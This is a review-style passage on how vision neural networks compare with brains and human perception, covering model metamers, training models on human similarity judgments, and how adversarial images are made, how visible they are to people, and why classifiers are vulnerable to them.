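Predicting brain responses from a model, without also doing the reverse, can hide information that only the model encodes. Suppose a brain region encodes only an animal's outline, while a network's layer encodes both outline and fur. The layer predicts the brain region perfectly if outline gets a weight of 1 and fur a weight of 0. In the other direction, the brain region predicts the layer's outline value but not its fur value, provided the pictures include hybrids in which outline and fur vary separately.

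Kohitij Kar, Sabine Muzellec and colleagues at York University in Toronto ran this reverse test on real networks and published it in Nature Machine Intelligence. They used 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against varied backgrounds, and 300 more that showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or artistic variations (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026). The networks predicted the recorded neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' internal features less well.

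This asymmetry could arise because researchers can record from only a few neurons, so a unit in the network might match a neuron that the electrodes missed. The team's comparison of brains with each other is some evidence against this explanation, because neurons from one animal are also a small sample, yet the asymmetry did not appear when the researchers predicted one brain from another. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2025) also uses other animals as a reference. The strictest comparison would pair each unit with exactly one neuron, while an unconstrained weighted sum is far looser. The paper proposes allowing only as much freedom as it takes to map one animal's responses onto another's.

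Muzellec concludes from the asymmetry that models thought to be brain-like rely on components that the brain does not appear to use. The asymmetry is weaker evidence that the models rely on these components than that the brain doesn't use them, because a model might not use a unit that no neuron predicts, just as a classifier that goes by outline doesn't use the fur value. But the team also reports that the parts of the models that match the brain better predict human behaviour, which suggests that the remaining parts account for some of the difference between models and people.

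### Pictures that a model treats as the same

Similarity tables and fitted predictions both depend on which pictures the experimenter uses. Model metamers are different pictures that the experimenter generates using the model itself, so that they produce nearly the same activations in it. A great many such pictures exist because a network that reduces a picture to a few hundred numbers must discard most of the information in it. Human vision discards information too, and in a metamer test experimenters check whether people also treat the model's metamers as alike.

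Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with a photograph and recorded its activations at one stage of a network. They then took a picture of random noise and changed its pixels step by step, leaving the network's weights alone, until the noise produced nearly the same activations. In the notation of later work, they minimised

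‖g(photograph) − g(picture)‖ ÷ ‖g(photograph)‖,

where g is the network up to the chosen stage and the bars measure the length of a vector. Every later stage works only from that stage's output, so the finished picture also gets the photograph's label. The researchers kept a picture only if its activations matched far better than those of two random photographs, on three separate measures, and if the network's label was indeed the same.

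People then sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories. They did well on metamers matched at an early stage of the network, where little information has been lost. Their performance fell with each later stage and ended near chance, although the networks recognised the metamers as easily as the photographs. Many late-stage metamers look like noise. Participants' wrong answers had no detectable pattern, so the pictures did not seem to look like some other object to them. The results were similar for two speech-recognition networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise to listeners choosing among 793 words.

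Three of the first five vision models ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting neural responses, so a model can rank high on that benchmark and still fail almost completely on this test.

Feather and colleagues tested several possible explanations. Networks that learned without labels had the same problem. So did networks trained to rely more on shape, which means a preference for texture doesn't explain the result. Adversarial training, in which a network learns the correct labels for adversarial images made during training, made the metamers of every vision network tested easier for people to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. Late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. With only 16 categories to choose from, people can also score above chance on severely distorted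 pictures.

Resistance to adversarial images does not seem to be what makes a network's metamers recognisable. Across 26 vision models, resistance and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained models were better on both. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet also resisted attacks equally well, but the one designed to avoid distortion when it shrinks an image had much more recognisable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex.

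The result also depends on how researchers look for metamers. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) showed people a generated picture and asked whether it looked more like the original photograph or the noise it started from. People chose the photograph about 5% of the time for a standard ResNet-50 and 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained one. That suggests closer agreement between models and people than Feather and colleagues found, but the task is easier, because people match the picture to an original beside it instead of naming the object with no original in view.

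Nanda and colleagues' results changed when they added a term to the quantity they minimised. A term that favours smooth, natural-looking pictures makes networks appear more human-like. One that favours pictures unlike the original makes almost every network, including the adversarially trained ones, appear to share nothing with people. No participants judged the pictures made with the second term. The researchers used the same software measure of visual distance to steer and score those pictures, which makes the score weaker evidence, though the published examples do look nothing like the originals. They recommend comparing networks without any added term. *MAME* (2026) instead uses people's responses to guide the search for pictures.

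In every version of the test, finding recognisable metamers can't rule out unrecognisable ones, because the search finds only a few of an enormous number of possible pictures.

### Training models to agree with people

If a model's arrangement of pictures differs from people's, one remedy is to train it on people's judgments, but even millions of human answers cover only a tiny fraction of the possible triplets. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues worked around this shortage in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They reweighted the activations of a large pretrained vision model to match the odd-one-out answers in THINGS. This "teacher" agreed with people on 61.7% of held-out triplets, against a ceiling of about 66.7%. They then used it to group the pictures in ImageNet and generate artificial judgments about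 as many triplets as they wanted. Finally, they adjusted other vision models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

The researchers tested the student models on new human judgments. Some triplets mixed very different things, which requires a sense of broad groups such as animals and artefacts. Before the extra training, the models chose people's usual answer on 36% to 57% of these triplets, compared with 33% for guessing. Afterwards they did so on 66% to 69%. People scored 62%. The models could score higher than people because the test counts the majority's answer as correct, and individuals sometimes disagree with the majority. The gain was smaller for triplets from a single category, where the lowest score rose from 46% to 59% and the best model stayed at 63%.

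Other results make it unlikely that the students had only learned to pass one kind of test. On the broad triplets, the correlation between their uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5 after training. With a single labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong. One of the original models represented lizards as similar to plants and fruit that shared their colours, textures or backgrounds, and training moved them closer to other animals.

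That still doesn't show which cues the student models use. A network could identify a lizard by its skin texture alone and then group it with other animals. A metamer test measures what a model ignores, and the researchers did not design the training to change that.

Mehta and Bonner reached high agreement with human judgments without training on them. They took a pretrained network, found the direction along which its activations for ImageNet pictures vary most, and split the pictures into two groups at the median. A split along the next direction made four groups, and they continued up to 64. They then trained hundreds of new networks from scratch to predict which group a picture belonged to, and compared each with a network of the same design trained on the usual 1,000 categories.

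Networks trained with only eight groups matched or exceeded the 1,000-category network in similarity to high-level visual cortex, both in brain scans of eight people and in recordings from two macaques. A label from eight equal groups carries 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for one from 1,000. The coarsely trained networks also matched human similarity judgments better than every other model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, which learned from far more data. But when the groups were derived from raw pixels, and so from properties such as brightness, the trained networks resembled the cortex less than an untrained network did.

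The pretrained network may have passed on human knowledge through its groups, especially if it is CLIP, which learned from captions. Groups derived from AlexNet gave similar results, but AlexNet also learned from human labels. Hand-made groups and broad categories from a dictionary-like database showed similar trends, but these contain human knowledge too. The experiment therefore shows that a little human knowledge is enough, but it doesn't show that none is needed.

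A network trained only to tell eight groups apart scores above CLIP, even though that training did not require it to learn the difference between two breeds of dog. Most pairs in these tables come from different broad groups, so a model's score probably depends much more on getting the groups right than on getting the details right.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, dispute both projects' assumption that there is one human arrangement to aim for. In their example, a model with fixed similarities compares pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. It groups the two vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. When the context is a picture of a deer, people group the two pictures with animals and pick the canoe. The researchers used the context picture c to determine a matrix A_c, and calculated the similarity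 of pictures i and j as xᵢᵀA_c xⱼ, so that the context can strengthen some directions in activation space and weaken others. This improved accuracy by up to 15% over a model that ignored context, including for models that already had Muttenthaler and colleagues' training.

Part of that gain is unsurprising given the design of the original experiment. Participants saw a central picture and chose the two surrounding pictures most similar to it. The researchers later turned these choices into triplets, with the central picture as the context, so a model without the context lacked the picture that people were comparing the others with. Similarity still depends on context, though. The 0.2 between the cat and the tiger applies to a particular question, and among curtains and upholstery people might well group the tiger with the cushion.

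### Whether capable models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that capable networks are converging on a shared way of representing the world, even when they differ in design and learn from different kinds of data. It argues that pictures and text are both products of the same world, and that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so models that perform more tasks should have less room to differ. People also learn from that world and perform many tasks in it. If the hypothesis also holds for people, better models should become more human-like even if nobody deliberately aligns them with people.

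Sanders and colleagues offer some of the better evidence for such a trend. They asked vision-language models to rate the similarity of 360 photographs of rocks on a scale from 1 to 9, for all 64,620 pairs. From the ratings they built an eight-dimensional map that placed similar rocks close together, then rotated and stretched it to match a map based on human ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, agreed closely with people on lightness (a correlation of 0.93), shininess (0.91) and grain size (0.86). The correlation for red versus green hue was only 0.32, but it rose to 0.80 when the model's map had ten dimensions. For ResNet-50, an older image classifier, the hue correlation was only about 0.01. GPT-4o's map predicted how people classify rocks better than the map made from human ratings did.

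The last finding may be partly due to the human data, because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, while the models could rate every pair. Rotating and stretching is also a kind of fitting, though a fairly limited one with eight dimensions and 360 rocks. More importantly, the models gave their ratings as text, so the results show that they can rate similarity much as people do, but not that their activation vectors have the same layout.

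Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report the opposite trend for vision. Networks at first became more like primates as they improved, but on three benchmarks that similarity has since levelled off and in some cases declined, while accuracy has kept rising to human level or above. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the networks may be finding visual strategies that primates don't use. Mehta and Bonner's results also cast some doubt on the view that networks become more like people as they become more capable, because small networks trained to distinguish eight groups outscored much more capable ones.

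Models also differ from one another. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models with different training tasks arranged the same pictures quite differently in their representations, and became much more alike only after learning from the same teacher model. Feather and colleagues found that other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers, so some of the differences between inputs that each network ignores are specific to that network. But the metamers that other networks could recognise tended to be the ones that people could recognise too. We would expect this if learning the task produces some common structure in any system, including people, and each network also develops some features of its own.

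## Why adversarial images look unchanged to people

An adversarial image is roughly the reverse of a model metamer, because it looks unchanged to a person but changes the network's label. In the best-known example, adding a little noise to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it "gibbon". The noise may be too faint for people to see, or they may see it and ignore it as irrelevant to what the photograph shows. It might also affect them slightly without their noticing, which only experiments can reveal.

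### How an adversarial image is made

An attacker raises a network's loss by adjusting the picture, without changing the weights that training adjusted to lower it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues explain in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that making one pixel slightly redder slightly changes the probabilities the network assigns to its labels. The gradient of the loss gives the effect of changing each number in the picture, so the attacker knows which numbers to increase and which to decrease.

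The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), does this in one step:

altered picture = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every number in the picture moves up or down by exactly ε, the perturbation budget. The budget caps each number separately, so the attacker gains by using all of it everywhere, even on numbers that have very little effect. The program then clips any value that has left the valid range, such as 0 to 255 (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this step as a way to keep the result a legitimate picture).

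Stronger attacks take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. An attacker may accept any wrong label or aim for a particular one. Some attacks limit the overall length of the change instead of the change to each number. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, distinguish perturbed photographs from "fooling" images, which are patterns that resemble nothing in particular but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. A network might label a set of slanted lines a "baseball" and something like television static an "armadillo". An evolutionary algorithm can produce such patterns by varying them at random and keeping those that raise the network's score for the chosen label. A fooling image has no original, so it has no perturbation budget and can't be judged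 on whether it looks unchanged. Researchers instead ask whether people can see any resemblance to the object the network named.

### Many small changes that add up

Suppose one unit in a network computes a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour picture. Each weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Adversarial perturbations are commonly allowed to change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

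If every change has the same sign as the weight it meets, each one adds 0.01 × 0.031 to the sum, and together they add

150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47.

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of the total then grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12.

Both patterns change every value by the same amount and would look like faint noise, but the aligned one changes the unit's response 388 times as much. That ratio is the square root of 150,528, the number of values in the image.

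The advantage should be smaller in smaller pictures. A 32-by-32 picture has only 3,072 values, and an aligned change of 8/255 shifts the same kind of unit by less than 1. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports results that fit this expectation. A standard ResNet-50 identified 74% of bird photographs at the larger size, but only 0.15% after an attack with a budget of 1/255. With the same budget, a ResNet-18 that sorted tiny pictures into ten categories fell from 92% to 39%. The difficulty of the tasks must explain some of this gap, because telling 200 species of birds apart is harder than telling ten broad categories apart. A ResNet-18 that sorted tiny pictures into 100 categories fell further, from 71% to 14%.

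A whole network is not a weighted sum, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* hypothesised that networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. It took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly between a photograph and its adversarial version. A network whose only nonlinear operation is to replace negative values with zero divides the space of possible pictures into regions, and it is exactly linear inside each one. If the assumption held, the two pictures should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes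 that this falsifies the assumption. It does falsify the strict version, but a line with many small kinks can still be nearly straight, so the number of boundaries alone doesn't show how far a network departs from linearity.

Attacks with larger budgets are further evidence that the linear approximation holds only close to the photograph. In a linear network, a budget 16 times as large would shift the scores 16 times as far. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the one-step attack produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. The gradient at the original photograph evidently predicts the scores poorly further away, which is why attackers recalculate it.

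Noise that is faint at every pixel can have a large total effect on a network because the small effects add up across pixels, but this doesn't explain why training gives the network weights that respond to such noise.

### What the eye can pick up

In the panda picture, the noise is smaller than one brightness level out of 255. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that an ordinary image file can't store it, and Zhou and Firestone add that such noise is often too small to change any pixel on a monitor. Someone who looks at the "altered" panda on a screen may therefore be looking at the original. If so, their failure to notice a difference isn't evidence about human vision, because the screen didn't show them the change that the network received.

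Larger changes do reach the eye, but people detect them only above a certain contrast, which is very roughly 1% for a pattern of light and dark stripes under good conditions. A budget of 1/255 allows pixel values to alternate between one level above and one level below a middle grey of 128, which gives a contrast of 1/128, or 0.8%. A budget of 8/255 gives about 6%. (The contrast of the light itself is somewhat higher, because a monitor's brightness doesn't rise in proportion to the pixel values.) So a change of 1/255 is close to the limit even on plain grey, while 8/255 should be visible there. Noise is harder to see in a photograph, especially in fur or leaves, which already contain much larger differences in brightness.

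Limited acuity can also hide adversarial noise. Elsayed and colleagues note that human vision is sharp only in about the central 5 degrees and becomes steadily coarser further out. The pictures in their experiment covered 14.2 degrees. At that size, a picture 224 pixels wide has about 16 pixels per degree. A person with normal eyesight can separate about 60 per degree at the centre of gaze, so contrast, not acuity, limits what people see there. Further from the centre, noise that alternates from one pixel to the next increasingly blurs into its average.

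The visual system also seems to pool features outside the centre of gaze, over areas that grow with distance from that centre. This preserves the general texture but not the exact position of each detail. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier work that used a model of this kind to generate pictures that people could not tell apart when they saw them briefly without moving their eyes. A CNN instead applies its filters at full resolution across the whole image. People can compensate by moving their eyes, so these limits don't hide noise from someone who has time to search for it.

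*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* includes a survey of 330 people. After seeing examples of a clean photograph and altered ones, they judged whether each of 50 bird pictures had been altered. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown clean and altered with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. People did poorly at the smallest budgets, spotted most alterations at 4 levels, and spotted over 80% at 8. A participant who called every picture altered would spot all the alterations, so the increase from one budget to the next is better evidence than any single rate. Seeing the same bird five times probably also helped people spot alterations.

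Adversarial noise with a budget of 8/255 is therefore visible, at least to people who know what to look for, contrary to the popular claim. At 1/255 the noise is more or less invisible, and that budget was enough to reduce the ResNet-50's accuracy on these birds almost to zero. Researchers can measure the visibility threshold for their own pictures instead of assuming one. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) did this with a pilot experiment before using its noise patterns to study brain responses.

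### Pixel distance and perceived distance

A perturbation budget measures change in pixels, which is a poor measure of how different two pictures look. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change with an overall length of 30 is enough to turn a black square 17 pixels wide completely white, which nobody would miss. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture, a change of the same length shifts each value by about 20 brightness levels. Moving a detailed photograph one pixel to the left can produce a change longer than 30, and hardly anyone would notice. Elsayed and colleagues observed that a given change can be more noticeable in dark areas.

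People's answers are stable when researchers add random noise with a length of up to 30, but less stable under some other changes of that length. Many had assumed that people would be equally stable under all of them. For a linear unit, the contrast between 0.12 and 47 shows why stability under random noise doesn't imply equal stability under other changes of the same length.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks to find image perturbations of the same length. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. Perturbations from the standard network barely affected their answers. With perturbations from an adversarially trained network and a length limit of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the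 original category. Perturbations aimed at a particular wrong category led participants to choose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Mixing in a real picture of the target animal, within the same limit, had no such effect.

The results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so they did not depend on a brief glimpse. Disrupting people's responses still took a perturbation about twice as strong as the one that disrupted the adversarially trained networks by the same amount.

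It is less clear whether these perturbations *fool* people. If a perturbation gives a picture of a dog the features of a frog, a person who answers "frog" has not clearly made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues also note that an altered photograph no longer shows a real scene, and there may be no fact about which animal it depicts. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that a small change in pixels can greatly change what people perceive. It also shows that changing an image in some directions alters the answers of both people and adversarially trained networks.

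A classifier can share those directions with people without sharing their boundaries between categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four adversarially trained classifiers and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. The pictures came from an image generator, so they looked like objects, though sometimes odd ones. Sixty people chose between the two models' labels for each picture. Each model predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures generated to make it disagree with another model. The majority answer of other people predicted those choices at least 85% of the time.

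Part of that result follows from the design. Two models always give opposite answers to a choice between two labels, so a participant always agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over all four models has to be about 50%. The experiment does show that no model was clearly closer to people than the others. A test of 17 other adversarially trained models that weren't used to make the pictures is more informative. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The way the pictures were made makes them unusual, so these figures don't apply to ordinary photographs.

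### Whether people can read fooling images

The influential paper "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" described its fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone doubted this and showed people several published sets of adversarial images. In most of their experiments, participants heard that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and had to guess which label it had chosen. In one experiment, they instead answered the question "What is this?".

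Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the percentage of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated the average percentage of pictures on which people agreed with the network.

| What participants saw | Choice | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
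| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static-like images | Which of 8 images fits the label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
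| Altered handwritten digits | 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in a corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures can differ because the first ignores how often each person agreed with the network. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a participant needed to match the network on only two pictures to count as above chance, and Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those who matched it on exactly one. By this method, about 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing. The observed 88% and 90% are far higher, so people do see something in the pictures. But none of the 335 participants in these two experiments agreed with the network on half of the pictures or more.

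Agreement also varied between images. One fooling image labelled "chainlink fence" does look like a chainlink fence, and people agreed with the label. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at chance or below. For at least three quarters of the images, the label people chose most often was not the network's.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were eliminating labels on the basis of colour or rough shape. For example, one image contains a glowing orange curve, which the network labels a volcano. Among random alternatives, "volcano" may be the only label that fits something orange. For ten such images, the researchers picked difficult alternatives by eye, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the volcano image. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing and 49.8% when the same ten images had random alternatives. Because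 the alternatives were chosen to be difficult, 28.5% is not a typical level of agreement either. But the network chose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, including the difficult alternatives, with confidence above 99%.

In other experiments by the same team, agreement fell to chance or below. For each of ten categories, the team used the fooling image that an earlier group of people had judged least like its label. The network was as confident about these images as about the most lifelike ones, but people chose its label less often than they would have by chance. The team also generated new static-like images, and none of them produced agreement significantly above chance.

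Chaz Firestone answered the criticism in a signed review that eLife published with the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. He argued by analogy that a diet is not totally ineffective if 95% of dieters lose weight, even if most of them lose very little. He and Zhou had set out only to refute the claim that the images were "totally unrecognizable", and he reported that one of the researchers who used that phrase now thought it might have been an overstatement. This is a fair defence of the narrow conclusion, but Zhou and Firestone also inferred "at least some meaningful degree of similarity" in the features that people and networks use. Mean agreement of 10% with the favourable images supports only a small amount of similarity.

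The reviewers pointed out that if two networks trained on different photographs also disagreed about fooling images, then disagreement between people and networks would not show a fundamental difference in how they classify. Dujmović and colleagues responded by testing ten networks on 20 images. Two networks chosen at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were close rivals. People were therefore not just disagreeing with the quirks of one network. But all ten networks use ImageNet's labels and presumably learned from the same photographs, so the comparison doesn't settle whether networks with different training would agree.

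Participants in both groups' experiments had to choose a label, as did the networks. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button for people because experimenters otherwise can't distinguish recognition from a lucky guess. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look *like* a dog without appearing *to be* a dog, and that a classifier can't express the difference. On that view, "bagel" is merely the best available label for a round golden blob. The network's 99% confidence is then stranger than its choice of label, and a person who chose the same label might well have been guessing.

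### Whether slight perturbations affect people

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda image, even in a forced choice, because of the limits of eyes and screens. Other researchers have tested slight perturbations directly, using brain scans and experiments on people's choices.

*Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2018) reports brain scans of three people, one of them an author, who viewed 40 photographs. For each photograph, they also viewed a slightly altered version that AlexNet misclassified and a noise-like image that AlexNet gave the same label as the photograph. In the brain's visual areas, the pattern of similarities among responses to the altered photographs largely matched the pattern for the originals, as their appearance would suggest. The pattern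 for the noise-like images did not. Scans average the activity of many neurons, so they could easily miss a small effect of the alterations.

Elsayed and colleagues looked for such an effect by making the task difficult. Their 38 participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by bursts of high-contrast noise, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". To make the perturbations more likely to work on people, they optimised them against ten networks at once and put a layer in front of each that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 levels, which people can see. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures, while the upright one succeeded at least 57% of the time.

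People made more errors with the upright perturbation than with the flipped control. Veerabadran and colleagues report an average increase of between 4 and 9 percentage points in their first experiment, which probably uses the same data because the number of participants matches in every condition. Not everyone showed the effect. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one.

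The upright perturbation may simply have covered the parts of the picture that people needed. In a later version without a time limit, 50 people confused cats and dogs 13.5% of the time with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that concealment could explain some of this difference. Concealment can't easily explain another result from Elsayed and colleagues, who perturbed a picture towards one of two wrong categories, such as an aeroplane towards "cat" or "dog", and offered only those two answers. People chose the targeted answer more often than chance for all three pairs of categories.

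Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they wanted. In the best-controlled experiment, the researchers might perturb one version of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They asked participants in some blocks of trials which picture looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. The same pair appeared with both questions, so a participant could not succeed by always picking the sharper or the noisier picture.

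Averaged over perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, people chose the picture that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The effect grew with the budget but was already reliable at 2 levels, where people chose the favoured picture on 52% of trials (Cohen's d = 0.18, conventionally a small effect). A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose the favoured picture 85.3% of the time. If we assume that every other answer was a coin toss, the perturbation determined about 4% of people's answers and 71% of the network's.

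The experiment had almost 400 participants, so the 52% result is unlikely to be due to chance. The same team repeated it with perturbations from two newer networks and different participants, and got 51.5% and 52.5%. No other group appears to have published a direct replication. Gaziv and colleagues found much stronger effects on people, but they used larger perturbations and adversarially trained networks, so their work doesn't confirm that perturbations of 2 brightness levels affect people.

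### Not visible, or visible and ignored

Zhou and Firestone's explanation, that the limits of eyesight and screens hide the changes, is convincing for the panda but can't cover every attack. Dujmović and colleagues mention attacks that recolour an object or turn it to an unusual angle, which people can see but which don't affect what they call the object. They also note that one algorithm produced some fooling images that people could partly read and others that they couldn't. There is no reason to think that only the unreadable ones depended on invisible details. Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations survived a layer that imitates the eye's blurring, which also suggests that the eye can pick them up. In such cases, people receive the information but give it little or no weight when choosing a category.

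Blurring a network's input or rounding off its pixel values could remove some of the disagreement between people and networks by reducing the effect of noise that people can't see. It wouldn't help with visible changes that people consider irrelevant, because the network would still need to learn that they are irrelevant.

Whether an adversarial image looks unchanged to people depends on the task they are given. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, most people who search for noise find it. People asked to name the object make relatively few errors even at 16/255. When people choose which of two altered images of omelettes is more like a cat, the noise affects their answers very slightly.

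Researchers who study adversarial images usually need only the claim that people would give the altered image the same name as the original, and they usually assume it. Elsayed and colleagues, for example, count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the *original* photograph, assuming that a small perturbation can't change the true category. Experiments on people support that assumption for noise generated using a standard network, but it fails for Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations, even though these are no larger than random noise that people ignore. Limiting the size of a perturbation therefore isn't enough to establish that people would still see the same object, and researchers have to check by showing people the altered pictures.

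## What adversarial images exploit in a model

Tiny changes to many pixels can together have a large effect on a network, but only if its weights respond to them. Researchers have proposed several reasons why training produces such weights, and three have experimental support. The network may rely on properties of the image that predict the label but that people don't use. Its weights may contain accidental flaws that another network with the same training would not share. Or it may encode so many features in one layer that slightly changing many of them also changes the one that decides the label.

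### Useful features that people do not use

The best-known explanation comes from Ilyas and colleagues. In their definition, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. (They first rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so that multiplying a feature by ten doesn't make it more useful.) A feature is *robustly* useful if it stays useful even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change to every picture:

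average of [lowest value of y·f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but an attacker who stays within the perturbation budget can reverse its prediction.

An example adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) shows how a classifier can be both very accurate and very fragile. Suppose each picture contains 100 weak cues to whether it shows a cat or an elephant. Each cue is a number that averages 0.3 towards the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 1, so a single cue is correct only about 62% of the time. If the cues vary independently, their average also has a mean of 0.3, but its standard deviation is 1/√100, or 0.1. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so a classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

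Now an attacker shifts each cue by 0.6 in the wrong direction. Their average now has a mean of −0.3, and the classifier is right 0.1% of the time. Each shift is smaller than the cue's variation from picture to picture, so it would be hard to notice in any one cue.

Each cue has a usefulness of about 0.3, which falls to about −0.3 under the worst change allowed by a budget of 0.6, so the cues are non-robust. With a budget of 0.2, they would be robustly useful because each would keep a usefulness of about 0.1, and the classifier would still be right 84% of the time. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the budget, which people choose based on what they consider a small change. Ordinary training doesn't take the budget into account, so it uses both robust and non-robust features.

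### The relabelling experiment

This explanation predicts that the perturbation in an adversarial image contains real information about the wrong label. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and chose a new label for each one. They perturbed each picture slightly until a standard network gave it the new label, then stored it under that label. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

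In one version they chose the new labels at random, so a person could not predict a picture's label from what it showed. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. This is a harder test because the visible content is now consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned only from the visible dogs would call ordinary dogs cats, and if it made the same kind of mistake for every category, it would score zero.

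*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment. The table, which includes a version of the original experiment with nine broad ImageNet categories, shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Nine ImageNet categories, Ilyas and colleagues |
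| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% or 11%. Perturbations that look like noise therefore taught the networks something that also holds for ordinary photographs.

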